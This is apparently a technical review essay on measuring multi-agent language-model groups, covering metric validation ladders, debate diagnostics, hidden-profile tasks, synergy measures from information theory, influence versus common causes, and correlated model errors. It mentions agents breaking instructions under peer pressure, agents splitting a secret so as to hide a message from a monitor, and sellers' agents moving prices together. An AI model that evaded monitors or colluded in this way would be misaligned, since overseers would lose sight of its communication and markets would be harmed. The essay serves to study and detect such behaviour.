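A metric can have a sensible formula and still fail to respond to what it is supposed to measure. Mazumder and colleagues tested for this by building a perturbation ladder for each metric. They raised the relevant pressure from low to medium to high, with 50 tasks at each level, and checked whether the score followed. They summarised the trend with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the score always rises with the level, −1 when it always falls, and 0 when there is no consistent trend.

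| What the researchers raised | Metric | Low | Medium | High | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure | Instruction decay | 0.068 | 0.097 | 0.139 | 0.211 (0.055 to 0.359) |
| Plausibility of the false claim | Consensus pollution | 0.401 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.411 (0.246 to 0.552) |
| Intensity of the planted leak | Cross-task leakage | 0.072 | 0.110 | 0.261 | 0.146 (−0.023 to 0.308) |
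| Separation between agents | Tracer durability | 0.727 | 0.605 | 0.360 | −0.313 (−0.455 to −0.141) |

All four scores moved in the expected direction, which is the paper's main test. This would happen by chance with probability $(1/2)^4$, or 0.0625. The intervals for three of the scores exclude zero, which is stronger evidence. The interval for leakage includes zero, so the leakage data are compatible with no trend. Average leakage more than tripled while the correlation stayed weak, which suggests that a few tasks leaked heavily and most leaked nothing at any level.

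A ladder like this shows that a metric responds to the intended pressure, but not that it responds only to that pressure. If stronger peer pressure also made conversations longer, a simple count of messages would rise too. The researchers write that the other metrics stayed stable while they raised one kind of pressure, but the published results do not support this, because their 600 scores are just enough for one metric on each ladder.

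The ladders also used only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that is easy to push into these failures. The instruction decay score might hardly change in Qwen, which broke its rules on less than 1% of turns in the main experiment. The ladders do not show that a group with a bad score will fail at its work, which the researchers leave to future studies.

### Measuring a debate without planting anything

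An experimenter who plants a false claim as a probe knows that it is false and which agent had it first, so measurements can be checked against those facts. But the probe shows only how the group handled that one item, and someone has to be able to plant it. A marketplace operator could put a harmless tracer in a listing. Putting a false claim into a working system is riskier, because agents may act on it. Passive measures work on any transcript, including one recorded before anyone planned to measure it, but they provide no known answers to check the results against.

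*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) develops passive measures for debates about city planning, politics and exam questions. In the city planning and politics debates, each agent states a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in every round. A language model also rates the reasoning behind each message from 0 to 1, and most of the measures give more weight to well-argued changes of position.

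Responsiveness measures how often agents move towards the others' previous average position. If the others averaged 1, an agent's move from −1 to 0 counts. The agent may have found their argument convincing or may have given in. The weighting for reasoning helps separate these cases only if the judge can tell whether the agent's stated reason is why it moved.

Influence asymmetry measures whether one agent dominates. An agent earns credit whenever another agent moves closer to the position it held in the previous round. If $p_a$ is agent $a$'s share of all credit among $A$ agents, then

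$$\text{asymmetry} = 1 + \frac{\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log A}.$$

The measure is 0 when agents have equal shares of the credit and 1 when one agent has all of it. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 0.42. This credit does not prove influence, because two agents can reach the same position independently.

Balance is meant to detect premature convergence. It compares the largest single-round fall in disagreement with the total fall over the debate, and penalises groups whose disagreement keeps rising and falling. If the standard deviation of positions goes from 1.6 to 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the largest fall is a third of the total and balance is about 0.67. If it drops straight from 1.6 to 0.4 and stays there, balance is about 0. But a group would also score about 0 if one agent revealed a decisive fact and everyone sensibly changed their minds at once.

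Pitre and colleagues tested these measures by disrupting one property of a debate at a time and recording how every score changed. When they made one agent dominate, the score for evenly shared influence fell by 83%, while the others fell by 26 to 34%. But when agents kept changing their positions without good reason, three of the four scores fell by similar amounts (52 to 58%). A low score therefore narrows down the possible problems but doesn't always identify which one occurred.

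On 100 exam questions, the average of these measures had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.57 with giving the correct answer, but only 0.17 to 0.20 with reaching consensus. When most agents started with a wrong answer, groups with high scores recovered in 74% of cases and groups with low scores in 40%. Part of this difference follows from how the measures are defined, because a group can recover only if agents change their answers, and two of the measures reward well-argued changes. The judge may also have recognised the correct answer when it rated the reasoning. That cannot explain the whole result, since balance does not use the judge's ratings and still had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.50.

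### What agreement can mean

Consensus is a poor guide to correctness because agents can end a conversation with "I agree" for different reasons. They may have shared their evidence and found that it supports one answer. Some may have deferred to the majority despite knowing something that contradicts it. Or the group may have settled the question before anyone mentioned the decisive facts.

Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and the facts supporting the right one are split among the members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example with four agents choosing where to evacuate. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill and that the two other towns are well supplied. Only one agent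 knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two each hold half the evidence that a fire has blocked the tunnel to East Town. North Hill is the right choice because it still has a usable road, but no agent can work this out alone.

Anthropic ran tasks of this kind with groups of four agents that discussed two options and then voted, for 400 episodes per model. The correct option won a majority in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 agents, and in 17 to 36% with the other models. Four agents voting by coin toss would reach a correct majority in 31% of episodes, so the other models' groups did little better than chance at best. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time, so the groups failed to pool what their members knew.

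Anthropic compares this to human groups, whose members often never mention what they alone know (premature closure) or do not press it once a consensus has formed (closer to deference). The accuracy figures cannot show which of the two occurred.

Li and colleagues tried to find where the process fails. On 18 tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7% of the time after an ordinary discussion and 92.6% of the time when every agent had to reveal all its facts in the first round. The agents could clearly use the facts once they had them, so the researchers conclude that groups fail because the facts don't get shared. That seems mostly right, but forced disclosure also reveals the facts before a majority exists, so agents have no majority to defer to when they first see them.

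Counting disagreement instead of agreement would not solve the problem, because dissent can either raise or lower a group's accuracy. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to dissent, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 88.9% to 30.6% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Trusting a single source can also be a mistake. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. In a hidden-profile task, an agent is right to accept a claim that only one peer can support, but doing so can be a mistake when a scout lies, so an observer cannot tell from the acceptance alone whether the agent was right.

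A more useful measure would be the share of privately held facts that appear in the messages before a majority forms. If three of the four evacuating agents back East Town after hearing only one of the four private facts, the score is 25%, which points to premature closure. If all four facts appear and an agent still drops a well-supported objection without giving a reason, deference is more likely. The observer has to know which agent held which facts. The designer of an experiment knows this, and in a working group a log of file reads would at least identify the documents that only one agent had opened.

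## Measuring joint dependence with information theory

In the evacuation task, the four agents together had enough facts to choose the right town, although none of them had enough alone. Information theory can quantify this difference between joint and individual knowledge. An observer can apply the same calculation to any recorded variable, such as a price, a file change or a guess, without interpreting what the agents wrote.

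### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. If $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because "heads" is usually a correct guess. A coin with two heads has 0 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

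$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average entropy that $Y$ still has once $X$ is known. Suppose a seller's price is high or low with equal probability, and a rival's price the next day matches it 90% of the time. An observer who knows the seller's price has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left about the rival's, down from 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, point out an advantage over ordinary correlation, which mainly detects straight-line relationships. Mutual information is zero only when the variables are completely independent.

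### Synergy and redundancy

Mutual information cannot show how information about an outcome is distributed across several agents. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two independent fair bits, one for each agent, and let the outcome $Y$ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Given only $X_1$ or only $X_2$, $Y$ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each variable alone provides 0 bits of information about $Y$. Together they determine $Y$ and provide 1 bit. Information that variables provide only jointly is called synergy.

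If both agents' bits are instead copies of the outcome, either one alone provides the full bit of information about it and the other adds nothing, which is called redundancy. The joint mutual information $I(X_1,X_2;Y)$ is 1 bit in both the synergistic and redundant cases, even though losing one agent would remove all the information in the first case and none in the second. Liardi and colleagues compare synergy to an encrypted letter sent with a second letter explaining how to decrypt it, and redundancy to the same plain letter sent twice.

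Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides the joint information into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1 + \mathrm{Un}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}.$$

$\mathrm{Red}$ is redundancy, $\mathrm{Syn}$ is synergy, and $\mathrm{Un}_1$ and $\mathrm{Un}_2$ are the information that only one source has. Each source's own information is its unique part plus the redundancy, so $I(X_1;Y) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Un}_1$, and likewise for $X_2$. This gives three equations for four unknowns. The data determine only the difference

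$$\mathrm{Syn} - \mathrm{Red} = I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y),$$

which is 1 for the exclusive-or and −1 for the copies. To get synergy by itself, an analyst has to add a definition of redundancy. A definition that finds 0.2 bits more redundancy will also find 0.2 bits more synergy.

### A guessing game without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of language models. In each round of a game, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't exchange messages, see one another's guesses or find out how many agents are playing. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

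Riedl's (2026) plain-language summary of the paper explains why this is hard. Suppose ten agents must make guesses that add up to 55. If they all guess 5, the total of 50 is too low, and if they all guess 6, the total of 60 is too high. If they all adjust in the same way, the total will swing between 50 and 60 indefinitely. Some agents need to guess differently from others, for example five guessing 5 and five guessing 6.

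In 7,150 preliminary runs with GPT-4.1, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. The main experiment used groups of ten, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. Every prompt told the agents to use binary search, guessing the middle of the range the feedback left open. The plain prompt added little else. The persona prompt gave each agent a short invented biography. The theory-of-mind prompt included a biography too, and told agents to consider what others might guess and to complement them.

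For agent $k$ in round $t$, Riedl records $X_{k,t}$, the agent's guess minus an equal share of the target. With a target of 55, the share is 5.5, so a guess of 7 is recorded as +1.5. The sum of these values is the group's error, $V_t$. All the measures quantify how well one round predicts the next, a time lag of $l = 1$. An outside observer who knew the target could calculate these measures from the log of guesses.

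### Three ways to look for synergy

The measure that Riedl calls the practical criterion compares the whole group with its members:

$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+l}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+l}).$$

The first term is how much information the group's present state gives about its next state. The sum adds up the information that each agent's present state gives separately about the group's next state. In the two worked cases, let $V_t$ be the outcome and suppose it stays the same in the next round. Then $S = 1 - (0+0) = 1$ for the exclusive-or and $S = 1 - (1+1) = -1$ for the copies. With ten copies, $S$ would be −9, because the formula subtracts the shared bit once for every agent although there is only one bit to predict.

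Redundancy can therefore hide synergy. Suppose three agents all know the same bit and each also holds one private bit. The group's state consists of the shared bit and whether the sum of the private bits is odd or even. If this state persists, it predicts 2 bits, while each agent alone predicts 1, so $S = 2 - 3 = -1$ even though the odd-or-even bit is pure synergy. Riedl acknowledges that a negative $S$ is inconclusive.

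*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding back $n-1$ times the information that all $n$ members share. In the example, this adds 2 and gives the right answer, 1. The correction raised $S$ from −1.39 to 0.66 for ten simulated birds flying in a rigid formation, and raised the average from −0.01 to 0.98 for schools of ten real fish. However, the corrected score is no longer a function of mutual information alone, because it also requires a definition of shared information.

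The second measure, emergence capacity, uses pairs of agents and does not need a variable for the whole group. For each of the 45 pairs in a group of ten, Riedl takes the two agents' current states as sources and their joint next state as the target, then calculates the pair's synergy using partial information decomposition. The group's score is the median synergy over all pairs.

The remaining measures use triplets:

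$$I_3 = I\bigl((X_{i,t},X_{j,t},X_{k,t});V_{t+l}\bigr), \qquad G_3 = I_3 - I_2^{\max}.$$

$I_3$ is how much three agents together reveal about the group's next error, $V$, $I_2^{\max}$ is how much the most informative pair among them reveals, and $G_3$ is the difference, $I_3 - I_2^{\max}$. If three agents copy one bit that determines $V$, $I_3$ is 1 and $G_3$ is 0. If $V$ depends on whether the sum of their bits is odd or even, both are 1. But $G_3$ can also be positive without synergy. If each agent controls a separate bit of $V$, $I_3$ is 3, the best pair has 2, and $G_3$ is 1, although all the information is unique. A high $I_3$ also doesn't imply good performance, because a group that swings between 50 and 60 forever is highly predictable but never succeeds.

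### What the shuffles destroy

Any of these scores can be positive by chance, so Riedl compares each with scores from shuffled versions of the same record. The shuffled versions serve as a null model, which shows what the record would look like without the property of interest. Here are four rounds by two agents whose guesses always add up to 10, and three ways to shuffle them.

| Version | Agent A | Agent B | Total | What the shuffle destroys |
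|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | – |
| Swap the agents' guesses in rounds 2 and 3 | 1, 8, 7, 4 | 9, 2, 3, 6 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | Stable roles, such as A guessing low |
| Shift only B's guesses by one round | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6, 9, 8, 7 | 7, 11, 11, 11 | The match between the agents' guesses |
| Reorder blocks of two rounds for both agents | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 7, 6, 9, 8 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | The longer sequence of rounds |

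Riedl describes two shuffles, one across agents and one across time. The shuffle across agents, which is the swap in the table's second row, leaves the total of every round unchanged, so any difference between the shuffled and real records must come from which agent made which guess.

The paper describes the shuffle across time inconsistently. According to the main text, it preserves each agent's own dynamics and disrupts the alignment between agents, which fits the third row. According to the appendix, it reorders blocks of two rounds for all agents together, as in the fourth row. The appendix's version preserves how agents compensate for each other within a round but disrupts the order of events. A score above this baseline therefore shows that the order of the rounds matters, but does not by itself show that the agents are coordinating.

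### Binning and small samples

Ten agents with 51 possible guesses each could produce far more combinations than a game has rounds. Riedl therefore sorts each variable into two bins, low and high, with about half the values in each. This makes estimation possible but loses detail, since a guess slightly above the median and one far above it fall in the same bin.

Even with two bins, mutual information estimated from a short record tends to be too high, because chance patterns look like dependence. For variables with $a$ and $b$ categories and $N$ observations, the excess is roughly

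$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}.$$

With 20 observed transitions between rounds, this bias adds 0.036 bits to the information between one agent and the group's error. Emergence capacity relates the four possible states of a pair to four possible next states, so its joint information is about 0.32 bits too high. Riedl warns that the bias can produce false findings of synergy, which is a serious risk here. The bias instead makes $S$ about 0.32 bits too low, because the formula for $S$ adds one inflated term and subtracts ten.

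Riedl uses several corrections. One adds half an observation to every category, so that four "high" guesses and no "low" ones give estimated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. Another, the Miller–Madow correction, raises each entropy estimate by an amount that depends on the number of categories observed and the length of the record. The main robustness test removes linear trends and then subtracts the median score of the shuffled records, which are equally short and so should have much the same bias. Riedl also repeats the analysis with three bins, but a pair then has nine present states and nine next states, and most of the 81 combinations will never occur in a short game.

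### What the experiment found

The share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between the three prompts. After bias correction, $S$ was typically above zero with every prompt, most clearly with the plain prompt ($p = 1.5\times10^{-16}$) and least clearly with the theory-of-mind prompt ($p = 0.02$). $I_3$ was positive only with the theory-of-mind prompt ($p = 3.5\times10^{-14}$; $p = 0.97$ and $0.85$ with the other two). Because the prompts were assigned at random, this is good evidence that telling agents to think about one another made the group's next error easier to predict from a few agents' guesses.

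It is weaker evidence that the prompt created synergy. With that prompt, $G_3$ was around zero, so three agents predicted the group's error no better than the best pair. Riedl concludes that the agents were aligning with the group's overall feedback and describes the resulting state as informationally redundant.

The results for emergence capacity also fit poorly with the paper's emphasis on the theory-of-mind prompt. Emergence capacity was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and only 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt. Yet Riedl's plain-language summary describes both $S$ and emergence capacity as significantly elevated with that prompt. With three bins, which prompts pass depends on the baseline. After linear trends are removed, the other two prompts pass and the theory-of-mind prompt fails ($p = 0.991$). Against simulated agents that follow a fixed binary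 search, only the theory-of-mind prompt passes ($p = 0.025$). Riedl considers the second test stricter, and it may be, but a conclusion that reverses when the baseline changes should be tested again with an analysis chosen in advance.

Riedl also examined whether synergy helps groups succeed. Successful groups stop early and leave short records, so the comparison uses only the first ten rounds and adjusts for the 23% of groups that had finished before then. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did ($\beta = 0.24$, $p = 0.014$). Each additional unit of redundancy multiplies the odds ratio for synergy by $e^{0.24}$, or 1.27. The interaction fits the idea that a team needs both a common direction and different contributions.

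However, this is one interaction in one task, and the study did not randomise the amount of synergy. An analysis of whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by increasing synergy gave an uncertain result ($p = 0.053$).

### Why so few single groups passed

About 3.5% of the 600 groups, or 21, had a $p$-value below 0.05 for $S$. If there were no effect, chance would produce about 5%, or 30 groups. Yet when Riedl combined all the groups, $p$ was below $10^{-16}$.

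Riedl combined them with Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the groups' $p$-values:

$$F = -2\sum_{g} \ln p_g.$$

If there is no effect, each group adds 2 to $F$ on average, so 600 groups should give an $F$ of about 1,200, with a standard deviation of 49. A much larger value requires either a few extremely small $p$-values or many moderately low ones.

The appendix doesn't explain which of these occurred, but its figures point to many moderately low values. Riedl's main analyses used 200 shuffles per group. If the real record counts as one of the 201 versions, no $p$-value can be below 1/201. Suppose all 21 significant groups had that value and the rest were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1. $F$ would then be about 1,198, which is no evidence of anything. (If the software instead recorded $p = 0$ whenever no shuffle matched the real score, a single such group would make $F$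 infinite. Several other combined tests in the appendix gave ordinary finite values, which makes this less likely.)

The appendix shows that $S$ was higher than the median of the group's own shuffles in at least three quarters of the groups. If 21 groups had $p$-values below 0.05, 519 were spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.5, and 60 were above 0.5, $F$ would be about 1,697 and the combined $p$-value about $10^{-19}$. A small shift in most groups can therefore produce a very small combined $p$-value even when very few groups are significant on their own.

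The replication with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had almost the same share of significant groups (3.3%) but a combined $p$-value of 1. The share of significant groups and the combined $p$-value are therefore poor guides to each other.

In this experiment, the single-group test flagged groups no more often than it would if there were nothing to find, so an operator could not use it to tell whether one particular group is coordinating. The combined result supports a claim about the 600 groups as a population. Fisher's method rejects only the possibility that no group had an effect, so it does not show that every group did. One short record is not enough for a similar combined test, but an operator who can run the same group many times could do one.

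### The case for a common definition

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that AI researchers need measures of this kind. Researchers use "synergy" for a team that outperforms separate agents, for interactions between parts of a neural network, and for the benefits of people working with AI. Without a common definition, they cannot compare these claims or properly disagree about them. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task, which is a claim that an experiment can prove wrong.

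Their framework also distinguishes redundant teams from synergistic ones, though people might call both well integrated. A redundant team is robust because its members can replace one another, whereas members of a synergistic team depend on one another's contributions, so losing one can destroy the result. A company that runs several agents to guard against failures would want redundancy and would treat a high synergy score as a warning.

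Riedl and Rosas respond to the objection that simpler measures would be enough. They see information decomposition mainly as a way to describe what those measures capture, not as a replacement for them. That seems right, and it is easier to defend than using a single synergy score as a test for emergence.

### Which definition of redundancy?

Redundancy has no agreed definition. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and review proofs that no definition can have all the properties researchers have wanted.

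The choice can change the result even in a simple case. Suppose a program change goes ahead only if two independent reviewers both approve it, and each approves half the time. Together their votes carry 0.81 bits about the decision, and each vote alone carries 0.31. One common rule, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' information, which gives a synergy of 0.5 bits. Riedl and Rosas also describe a definition based on how much someone could disclose about the decision without revealing anything about either vote. That definition gives a synergy of 0.31 bits.

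The problem is worse for emergence capacity. Suppose the two sources are independent bits and the target is a copy of both. $I_{\min}$, the redundancy function in Riedl's main analysis, gives 1 bit of redundancy even though the sources have nothing in common, because it compares the amount of information each source provides about the target, not the content. $\mathrm{Syn} - \mathrm{Red}$ is $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$ here, so $I_{\min}$ must also give 1 bit of synergy.

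Emergence capacity has the same structure, since it uses two agents' present states to predict both of their next states. Two agents that never affect each other would score 0.53 bits of synergy if each were in its low or high state equally often and repeated its last state 90% of the time. Liardi and colleagues say that one would expect low redundancy and high unique information from a similar pair of unrelated series.

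Whether the shuffles remove this false synergy depends on which version Riedl used. Shifting each agent's series separately preserves the agents' habits, so the baseline contains the same false synergy and the two cancel. Reordering blocks of two rounds for all agents together breaks about half the steps from one round to the next. In a long record, the baseline would then be about 0.14 bits, leaving 0.39 bits of false synergy. The finding that 32% of groups had significant emergence capacity is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

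Riedl repeated the analysis with minimum mutual information, but that rule has the same flaw. Riedl calls it conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but for two sources, overestimating redundancy also overestimates synergy. Riedl and Rosas now recommend two checks that would be valuable here. The first is to add a second measure from a different family, which could give a different result. The second is to test the whole calculation on cases with known answers, including copied bits and the exclusive-or.

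$S$ avoids this problem because it contains only mutual information. *Greater than the parts* (2021), a review of this approach to emergence, stresses that such criteria do not depend on the choice of redundancy function. The correction by Sas and colleagues depends on that choice. For two independent agents that each preserve their own bit, $S$ is correctly 0, but the correction with minimum mutual information as the redundancy function raises it to 1.

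### Other limits

$S$ can be positive even when agents do not take one another into account. Suppose three agents guess high or low at random, and the group's next error depends only on which guess was in the majority. The majority gives 1 bit of information about the next error, enough to predict it perfectly, while each agent's guess gives only 0.19 bits. $S$ is then $1 - 3 \times 0.19$, or about 0.43. This synergy is mathematically real, but it comes from the rule that combines the guesses. Riedl's game also combines guesses, and it sends every agent the same feedback, which is a common cause of their next moves. The simulated binary-search agents in Riedl's baseline all make identical guesses, so they lack the random differences that produce synergy in this example.

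Measures based on pairs of agents miss synergy that only appears among three or more. If an outcome depends on whether the sum of three agents' bits is odd or even, no pair of agents gives any information about it. A full decomposition would find this synergy, but it has 18 parts for three sources and 7,579 for five, and Riedl and Rosas call it intractable for six or more. The triplet measures help, but they would miss dependencies that only appear among four or more agents, which a group of ten could have.

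The multi-agent evidence also comes from a single task, as Riedl acknowledges. Identical agents usually fail at this task, which makes it suitable for the purpose but a poor guide to how common synergy is elsewhere. Even within the task, the results for $S$ varied between models. The combined test was significant for Llama 3.1 70B ($p = 0.015$) and Qwen3 ($p = 0.0002$) but not for Gemini 2.0 Flash ($p = 0.66$), even though Gemini's groups succeeded most often of the four additional models. Some of the bias-corrected tests for Gemini were significant, so the two kinds of test gave conflicting results here as well.

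Synergy does not measure harm. Two agents could split a password into two random-looking strings, so that one string alone reveals nothing about the password but both together determine it. The same method can protect the password from a thief or hide a message from a monitor, and the synergy is equal in both cases. Redundant behaviour can be just as harmful. Suppose ten sellers move their prices together between a high level and an even higher one, and stay at each level for weeks. Each seller's price today then largely predicts what the group will charge tomorrow, so $S$ will be strongly negative and a screen for high synergy would miss this market.

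## Telling influence between agents from common causes

Agents can behave alike because they influence one another, because they share a disposition, such as the same underlying model, or because they share an input, such as the same price feed. For example, ten sellers whose prices rise and fall together may be copying one another, or they may be copies of one model responding to wholesale costs in the same way.

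Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example might have inspired Ian. They might both enjoy thrills, which led them to become friends and also to jump. Or the bridge might have been collapsing, so that jumping was safer than staying. Restraining Joey would have helped to keep Ian on the bridge only in the first case.

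### Why records of linked agents are not enough

Shalizi and Thomas draw a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. Each agent $i$ has hidden traits $X_i$, which for an AI agent could include its model and private instructions, and its behaviour at time $t$ is $Y_i(t)$. Arrows run from an agent's traits to its behaviour at every time, and from its earlier behaviour to its later behaviour. Arrows also run from the traits of two agents to the link between them, $A_{ij}$, because similar agents tend to connect, which sociologists call homophily. The disputed arrow runs from agent $j$'s earlier behaviour, $Y_j(t-1)$, to agent $i$'s current behaviour, $Y_i(t)$.

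If we erase that arrow, another path still connects the two behaviours:

$$Y_j(t-1) \leftarrow X_j \rightarrow A_{ij} \leftarrow X_i \rightarrow Y_i(t).$$

What $j$ did is evidence about $j$'s traits. Because the agents are linked, $j$'s traits are evidence about $i$'s traits, which affect what $i$ does next. So $j$'s past actions predict what $i$ does next, whether or not $j$ influences $i$.

Suppose half of a company's review agents are cautious and reject 90% of changes, while the other half are bold and reject 10%. Every agent decides independently, but each is linked only to agents of its own type. If an agent's partner rejected a change yesterday, the agent rejects one today with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If the partner accepted, the probability is 0.18. Controlling for the agent's own decision yesterday doesn't remove the difference. Among agents that rejected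 a change yesterday, the probability of another rejection is 0.89 if the partner also rejected and 0.50 if it accepted. An observer could easily mistake this for strong peer influence, although there is none.

Shalizi and Thomas conclude that the effect of $Y_j(t-1)$ on $Y_i(t)$ is unidentifiable when hidden traits affect both links and behaviour and the analyst makes no assumptions about the form of these effects. A process with influence and a process without it can then produce exactly the same distribution of records, so more records of the same kind would not help. Assuming that all the effects are linear does not solve the problem.

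The effect is identifiable if observed traits account for everything in $X$ that affects behaviour, or for everything in $X$ that affects links. In the example, a label giving each agent's type would be enough, because cautious agents reject 90% of changes whatever their partners do. An operator who knows every agent's model and full instructions may come close to meeting the first condition, and one who assigned the links can meet the second. An outside observer usually doesn't know the agents' full instructions or how the links were formed.

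Some researchers have tried to separate influence from similarity by studying one-way links. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while similarity is mutual. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks with no influence at all. The influence estimates for the two directions still differed systematically, and the difference had the same sign in about 77% of the networks.

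Shalizi and Thomas also suggest a test that ignores links. The analyst divides the agents into random halves many times and checks whether, on average, one half's past helps to predict the other half's present. Any predictive power would indicate influence, although they warn that the test may rarely detect it. The test also assumes that no changing outside event affects both halves, which is often false for AI agents that read the same data.

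### When agents receive the same input

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) describes two students, Cam and Sam, who live in a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants replace the grocery store and gym. Cam gains weight quickly, while Sam resists for several months before gaining weight too. A researcher who saw only their weights might conclude that Cam had influenced Sam.

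AI agents can produce the same pattern on a shorter timescale. If one seller's agent checks a cost feed every minute and another checks it every hour, the slower agent will seem to follow the faster one whenever costs change. Knowing who moved first therefore doesn't rule out a common cause. Ogburn thinks comparing people only within the same community may be a good solution if the communities are clearly defined and known. AI agents could be grouped in a similar way using a log of the files and feeds each one read. Moltbook's instruction files were one such shared input.

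### How much agreement to expect without contact

Among copies of one model with identical instructions, traits hardly differ, so the observer mainly needs to know how often one copy would make the same choice alone. If independent copies choose option $k$ with probability $p_k$, the expected share of pairs that agree is

$$\sum_k p_k^2.$$

If agents independently choose one option with probability 0.6 and each of four others with probability 0.1, two agents both choose the favourite 36% of the time and agree on one of the other options 4% of the time. So 40% of pairs agree without any contact.

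In the Anthropic experiment where 18 of 30 agents chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop", both agents chose that name in $(18 \times 17)/(30 \times 29)$, or 35%, of all pairs. Independent copies that each choose the name 60% of the time would produce about the same figure. But the 60% comes from the group itself, so the two figures would be close whether or not the agents influenced each other. To test for influence, the observer needs to know how often copies choose the name when they have had no contact. If isolated copies chose it half the time, 18 or more agents would choose it in about 18% of groups of 30. If they chose it 10% of the time, this would almost never happen by chance.

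Anthropic's other examples vary in how clearly they point to a common cause. In a fiction workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in separate runs cannot influence one another, so the title almost certainly came from the model's habits. Anthropic also asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive, and over half built ray tracers (programs that draw images by simulating light) or self-hosting compilers. These agents could communicate, so shared habits and imitation could both have contributed.

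The choice probabilities used to calculate expected agreement must be estimated for the same input as well as the same model. Suppose agents always choose A on one task and B on another. Pooling the two tasks equally gives each option a probability of 0.5 and an expected agreement of 50%, but independent agents given the same task would always agree. For two different models, the expected agreement is $\sum_k p_k q_k$, where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the two models' probabilities of choosing option $k$.

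### Different models make similar mistakes

Using several models does not bring this baseline down to chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers that models had given separately to multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. One tempting wrong answer per question would be enough to explain this. If each model chose it on 75% of its errors, the expected agreement would be about 59%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

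Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

In Kohli's study, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ independent votes. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79. Kohli measured a question's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.060, so most of the correlation did not come from difficulty measured this way. But this measure would miss questions that are easy for people and hard for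 every model.

Forecasts also have correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. However, if error means the forecast minus the outcome, forecasters' errors can be correlated just because they share the same outcomes. If one forecaster always said 50% and another always said 60%, their errors would have a correlation of 1. The human range also comes from other research. The correlation between the models is clearly high, but how far it exceeds the correlation between people is less certain.

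Correlations between pairs of agents also don't always show how often the whole group fails together. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors. All three fail together one time in eight if their errors are fully independent, one time in four if the number of wrong agents is always odd, and never if that number is always even.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and an incorrect answer key for a few of them would also make every model appear wrong.

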